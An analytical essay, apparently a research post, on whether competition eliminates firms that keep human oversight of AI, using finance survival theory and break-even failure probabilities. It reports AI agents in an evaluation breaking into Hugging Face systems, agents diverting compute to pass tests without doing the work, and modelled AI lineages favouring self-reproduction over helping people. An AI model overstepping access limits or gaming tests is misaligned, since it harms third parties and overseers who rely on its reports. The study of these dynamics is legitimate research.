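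Researchers would also need to link accounts to people and record deposits, withdrawals and spending. Otherwise, they could mistake a losing trader who adds money to her account for a survivor, or a winner who withdraws her profits for someone the market drove out. To measure a group's influence on prices, they would need to estimate how prices would differ without its orders, since a group can trade heavily without moving prices much.

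Researchers could separate the effects of income and entry more cheaply in a laboratory by randomly assigning people to three kinds of market. In the first, traders would start with some wealth and receive no outside money after that. In the second, everyone would also receive a fixed income each round, which they could not bet before receiving it. In the third, a newcomer would replace anyone who went broke. If the theory is right and people save at similar rates, mistaken traders' share of wealth should shrink toward zero in the first market. In the other two, it should level off where new money balances their losses.

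## What the finance results imply for firms cautious about delegating to AI

Some writers on AI risk expect competition to force companies to hand decisions over to AI. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI systems will eventually make better and faster decisions about investment, supply chains and much else. Companies that keep strict human oversight would then probably be at "a significant competitive disadvantage" and might even become uncompetitive.

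Hendrycks (2023) made an earlier, evolutionary version of the argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. In his scenario, people check AI output carefully at first, then drop the checks after months or years without errors. Companies and countries that resist "will simply be outcompeted". A reply on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), asked for a formal model instead of verbal arguments.

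*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) applies the argument to the companies that build AI. These companies are delegating their own research to AI agents, which increasingly do the work, review it and decide what to do next. The tasks that people keep then limit how fast the research can go. Suppose a project takes people 100 days, with 60 for the work, 30 for review and 10 for decisions, and AI does each stage 50 times as fast. Delegating the work cuts the project to 41 days, delegating review as well cuts it to 12, and delegating decisions too cuts it to two. A company that kept only the decisions for people would take about six times as long as a rival that delegated all three stages.

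Pistillo and colleagues report that AI agents led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People still made the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model.

A cautious delegator is a firm that gives AI fewer decisions, or keeps more human checks, than would maximize its expected profit in normal times. The claim that competition eliminates such firms resembles the claim that markets drive out cautious traders. But the survival theorems are about people betting on assets, so applying them to delegation is an inference.

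*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) describes cutting working hours while competitors expand as "a recipe for bankruptcy", and cites Alchian for the idea that firms risk elimination if they fail to maximize profit. But Alchian required only positive profit for survival, which would let a cautious firm last as long as it covered its costs.

Most organizations still limit what AI agents can do on their own, although use of agents has risen sharply in a year. Salivio (2026) reports these findings in *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key*, from a survey of 1,100 developers and technology professionals by Stack Overflow, a programmers' website. Some firms delegate heavily, often without matching controls. According to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026), 41% of 1,754 business and government leaders said their agents could make or approve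 material decisions, but only 6% could monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them.

### Knowing how reliable AI is

An accurate trader knows the true odds. The closest equivalent for a firm is knowing how often AI makes mistakes in the firm's work and what those mistakes cost. A cautious firm that checks AI more than its rivals do is the accurate one if AI fails more often than those rivals think, but it is paying for checks it doesn't need if AI is more reliable than it believes.

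Managers don't seem to know the benefits of AI precisely, let alone the risks. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed 734 financial executives. The executives' figures for revenue and employment implied that AI had raised productivity by about 0.6% in 2025, but when asked directly, they put the gain at 1.8% on average (*AI Survey Appendix*). Baslandze and colleagues think the difference probably reflects revenue that has yet to arrive and quality improvements that revenue doesn't capture, so it doesn't prove that the executives were overconfident.

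Even a cautious firm that judges AI correctly lacks a protection that a cautious trader has. In the coin market, the half Kelly trader stopped falling behind once the price matched the true odds, because nobody who knew the odds wanted to bet any more. But suppose a cautious firm makes a product for $90, and a firm that delegates more makes the same product for $87. If competition pushes the price down to $88, the heavy delegator still earns a dollar on each sale and the cautious firm loses two. To stop losing money, the cautious firm must cut its costs or find customers who will pay extra for human checks. This inference is perhaps the strongest support for Kulveit and colleagues' claim.

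Some kinds of knowledge about an AI may also be of little use to a firm. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models machines whose software determines how much of their output becomes consumer goods and how much becomes more machines like themselves. If buyers can see exactly how the software behaves, machines that favor their own reproduction sell for less and die out. But if buyers can judge only from imperfect signs of performance, the only stable outcome is that machines produce only more machines.

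Small distortions are hard to detect. As a distortion gets smaller, the market's penalty for it shrinks much faster than the machine's advantage in reproducing. The extreme result depends on machines that copy themselves without limit, but it suggests that a firm may earn little by paying to find small distortions in its AI, even if those distortions eventually matter to everyone.

### Reinvesting more profit

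In the finance models, a trader can make up for worse bets by saving more. A cautious firm could similarly pay smaller dividends and reinvest the difference. This favors cautious firms with patient owners, but only while the gap in profits is small.

Suppose two firms each have $100 million in revenue and $8 million in profit, and pay out half the profit. One then delegates more to AI, which raises its annual profit by another $0.6 million (0.6% of the original revenue) each year, and it reinvests all the extra profit. In the first year, the cautious firm can match its rival's investment by paying out $3.4 million instead of $4 million. By the fifth year it can pay out only $1 million, and by the seventh it can't match its rival's investment even if it pays out nothing.

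The 0.6% matches the average productivity gain in Baslandze and colleagues' survey, although the gain exceeded 2% in finance and high-skill services. These figures measure the benefit of using AI at all, not how much more a firm would earn by removing human checks, and the median firm expected to spend only $35,000 on AI in 2026. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues found even less effect in *Firm Data on AI*. Nine in ten executives saw no impact on productivity over the past three years, and on average they expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three.

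Some checks on AI may save firms more than they cost. The EY survey linked wider control over AI agents with greater reported savings, but well-run firms may be better at both, and EY sells companies advice on such matters. At frontier AI companies, caution could be far more damaging than these surveys imply. If human decisions make each project take six times as long, no plausible cut in dividends would make up for the delay.

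### Losses that fall on other firms

When markets are incomplete, an accurate trader may have no way to profit from a rival's mistake. A firm that is cautious about delegating to AI faces a similar problem, because it can't easily buy a security that pays out when a rival's AI fails. The rival also may not pay for all the damage its AI causes, which puts the cautious firm at a further disadvantage.

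In the summer of 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) recounts that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part. No amount of care by Hugging Face with its own AI would have stopped OpenAI's agents from attacking it.

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models this kind of loss. Firms give computing capacity to AI agents, which divert some of it to unauthorized tasks, such as passing tests without doing the work. A common loss becomes more likely as agents across the economy divert more capacity. Prices provide some discipline, because useful AI work becomes more valuable as it becomes scarcer. But each investor treats the chance of a common loss as fixed, so the market can invest too much in AI.

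Suppose there are 100 equal firms. Delegating heavily to AI raises a firm's income by 0.5%, but each firm that does it adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of an event that destroys 20% of everyone's income. The risk one firm adds costs that firm an average of only 0.02% of its income. If all 100 firms delegate heavily, each gains 0.5% and loses an average of 2%. A firm that holds back while the other 99 delegate still loses an average of almost 2%, and it misses the gain.

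Extra checking doesn't always help in Pinter's model. When all firms spend more on verifying their agents' work, wages rise, which makes useful AI work less profitable and partly cancels the benefit. Moving money from AI capacity to verification can leave people better off if firms do it together. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible parameter values. These values are guesses rather than measurements, but the central ones imply that common risk currently adds little to diversion.

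*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes another shared loss. When firms all automate, they destroy customer demand. The problem is worst in fragmented industries, where each firm bears only a small part of the loss it causes.

### Failures that hit heavy delegators together

A trader who prepares for disasters falls behind between them and catches up when one arrives. A firm that is cautious about delegating to AI could do the same if an AI failure did more harm to firms that delegate heavily. Of the five conditions, this one supports caution most clearly.

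Firms that delegate heavily to AI can keep growing as a group if they fail at different times, because the survivors can take over the customers and assets of those that fail. If they all fail at once, the cautious firms can expand instead.

Brennan and colleagues give an extreme example of a common failure, in which every copy of an AI fails at once. Suppose one action succeeds in 80% of generations and a second action succeeds in the other 20%, and a copy reproduces only if it takes the action that succeeds. An individual copy does best by always taking the first action, but if every copy does so, the whole line dies out the first time the second action is the one that succeeds. The line grows fastest if 80% of copies take the first action and 20% take the second, even though a copy then succeeds only 68% of the time on average. If each success leaves two copies, the line typically grows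 by 21% a generation.

Several studies suggest that AI systems make similar mistakes. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between price and value, then compared what was left. The more capable two models were, the more their remaining behavior moved together, whether or not they came from the same company, which made no significant difference. Averaging any number of models could remove only about half of a single model's variance.

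In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, AI traders made prices more accurate when their information was good. When they all read false commentary that a stock was overvalued, pricing errors were five to seven times the baseline. Ross and colleagues leave open whether the same would happen outside financial markets, but there is some evidence from other tasks. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites findings that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which employers could be worse off when they all screened applicants with the same model.

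These studies measure models' mistakes, not firms' losses. They do not show that more human checks would let a firm escape a shared failure, as a cautious firm would need to do.

### The break-even probability

How likely does a common failure have to be for caution to pay? Suppose caution reduces a firm's capital by 1% a year relative to a heavy delegator's. A common failure would cost the heavy delegator half its capital and the cautious firm nothing. If *c* is the yearly cost of caution, *L* is the share lost in a failure and *p* is the yearly chance of one, the two firms grow equally fast in the long run when

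*p* = log(1 − *c*)/log(1 − *L*)

With these numbers, *p* is 1.45%, or one failure every 69 years. The table gives the break-even probability for other cases.

| Yearly cost of caution | Failure costs 20% of capital | Failure costs 50% | Failure costs 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% (every 22 years) | 1.5% (every 69 years) | 0.4% (every 229 years) |
| 3% | 13.7% (every 7 years) | 4.4% (every 23 years) | 1.3% (every 76 years) |
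| 10% | 47% (every 2 years) | 15% (every 7 years) | 4.6% (every 22 years) |

The first example also shows why it matters whether firms fail together. If a large group of heavy delegators failed independently, with survivors taking over from the rest, the group would grow at its average rate. Cautious firms would then outgrow the group only if each heavy delegator's chance of failure were above 2% a year, compared with 1.45% if they all failed together. If a failure destroyed everything a firm had, the threshold would be 1% with independent failures, but if all heavy delegators failed together, any chance of failure would be enough for cautious firms to outgrow them in the long run.

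Losses that spread to others weaken the case for caution. If the failure also cost the cautious firm a quarter of its capital, the break-even probability would rise from 1.45% to 2.5%. If both firms lost half, caution would offer no advantage at any probability of failure.

A firm can delegate some of its work to AI and keep the rest. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models people who can either rely on AI or keep the ability to work without it. Independent people have fewer children by a fixed proportion, but only they have children in a generation when AI fails. The share of independent people that maximizes long-run population growth equals the chance of failure divided by that proportion. If AI has a 2% chance of failing and independence reduces the number of children by 10%, that share is 20%.

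Extending this result from the growth of a population to the growth of a firm's capital is an inference, but it would mean keeping a fifth of the firm's work in a form that people could continue without AI. If the chance of failure fell to 0.5%, the best share would fall to 5%, so more reliable AI would favor less caution but still some.

Nobody knows the probability of a failure large enough to matter here. The example shows only that a small yearly cost can be worth paying to avoid a rare but very large loss.

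### Impatient investors

Managers who depend on outside money may not last long enough to benefit from caution. Suppose the chance of failure is 3% a year, about twice the break-even probability in the first example. The chance of going ten years without a failure is still 74%, and the cautious firm would then have about 10% less capital than its rival. The chance of going 20 years without one is 54%, and the gap would then be 18%.

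Investors watching these results couldn't easily tell a firm paying for protection from a badly run one. Like the fund clients who withdrew after losses, they might move their money at the wrong time. Kulveit and colleagues expect investors to prefer AI-driven companies because AI is easier to copy and scale up than human expertise. They base this on incentives and give no data on which firms investors have funded.

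This condition therefore probably hurts cautious delegators until a failure happens. Firms that fund their growth from their own profits, or whose owners are willing to wait, are less exposed to it. After a failure, investors might leave the firms that delegate heavily instead.

### When shared failures favor AI that helps people

In their main model, Lo and Zhao apply the same reasoning to AI systems. The model tracks lineages, groups of AI copies that share things like weights and infrastructure. A copy can use all its resources to reproduce or give up some of them to provide a service to people. Lo and Zhao call providing the service aligned behavior, whatever the system's internal goals.

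Helping people slows an AI lineage's reproduction in normal times. Making people richer or more numerous doesn't make up for this, because lineages that never help can also benefit. But a shared failure can disable every copy in a lineage at once. People may then choose to restore the copies that helped them, so helping can insure a lineage against such failures.

If people provide only this restoration, the share of helpful behavior that makes a lineage grow fastest is

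*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *h*)/(2*s* − 1)

or zero if that is negative, and it can't exceed one. Here *p* is the chance of a common failure in each generation and *c* is the cost of helping. People restore a helpful copy with probability *s* and a selfish one with probability 1 − *s*, and *h* is the AI's ability to restore itself relative to people's ability to restore it. The table uses a 2% chance of failure and a 10% cost of helping.

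| Chance that people restore a helpful copy | AI's own restoring ability relative to people's | Helpful share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 20% |
| 95% | 0% | 15% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 95% | 10% | 4% |
| 85% | 0% | 0% |
| 100% | 21% | 0% |

Selection stops favoring helpful behavior once AI can restore itself about a fifth as well as people can, however carefully people choose which copies to restore. It also stops if people restore helpful copies less than about 86% of the time, even if AI can't restore itself at all. Growth in the AI population can have the same effect as AI restoring itself, because each AI then gets less help from people.

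People may also stop choosing carefully. Telling helpful AI from selfish AI takes effort, and everyone shares the benefit, so people who skip the effort may do better than those who make it. Lo and Zhao sampled 400,000 combinations of assumed values, all of which assumed that AI cannot restore itself. Selection favored some helpful behavior in only 7.9% of the combinations, and favored enough of it for people to survive alongside a very large AI population in 2.4%. They stress that these percentages are not real-world probabilities.

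The model concerns which AI lineages spread, so it doesn't show which firms survive. But it depends on people's choices, which might include those of cautious delegators. A firm that keeps staff who can evaluate AI and rebuild systems after a failure pays for an ability that also benefits its competitors. If competition eliminated such firms, AI might also have less incentive to help people. This is an inference, and Lo and Zhao acknowledge that selection by the organizations that build and deploy AI could work differently from their model.

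### How firms differ from traders

Firms copy each other, unlike traders in the basic survival theorems. Hendrycks expects companies with less capable AI designs to copy better designs, so caution could disappear even if no cautious firm went bankrupt. Copying can also help a cautious firm, which can wait for rivals to discover which tasks AI handles safely and then delegate those tasks itself, missing only the profits it could have made while waiting.

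Large firms may also have advantages that small ones lack. In the coin market, a trader with twice the wealth just makes bets twice as large, but Pistillo and colleagues report that AI companies expect an early advantage to compound into a lasting lead. If the companies are right, caution would cost a firm more as it fell further behind. If that cost rose from 1% to 3% a year, the break-even probability would rise from 1.45% to 4.4% in the example where failure costs half a firm's capital. The outcome could then depend on which firm led at the start, as in Zhang's markets with a tipping threshold.

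Bankruptcy makes early losses matter more. In the theorems, a trader left with a millionth of her former wealth can still recover, but a firm has fixed costs and closes long before its wealth falls that far. Suppose a cautious firm loses 3% a year relative to its rival and has to close once it is half as large. It can wait about 23 years for a failure that hurts its rival. Even at the break-even probability of 4.4% a year, there is a 36% chance that no failure comes in time. One large failure can also bankrupt a firm that delegates heavily, so bankruptcy favors whichever kind of firm avoids heavy early losses.

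Managers can change how cautious they are, unlike the traders in most of the theorems. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) describes an experiment in which people chose whether to use a pricing algorithm and whether to keep control over it. Algorithms that lead to collusion when every firm uses them could make a market more competitive when only some people adopted them and kept control over them. The effects of delegation can therefore depend on how many others delegate, which is not captured by a model where each firm's level of caution is fixed.

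Managers can also act together or follow a common rule, which would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of caution. They can also become more cautious without any firm failing. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports surveys of organizations that use autonomous agents. In July 2026, 75% of respondents said their organizations already let agents make some changes to live systems without human review, or planned to within a year. In August, the figure was 56%. The two surveys may have reached different kinds of organization, so the real change could be smaller.
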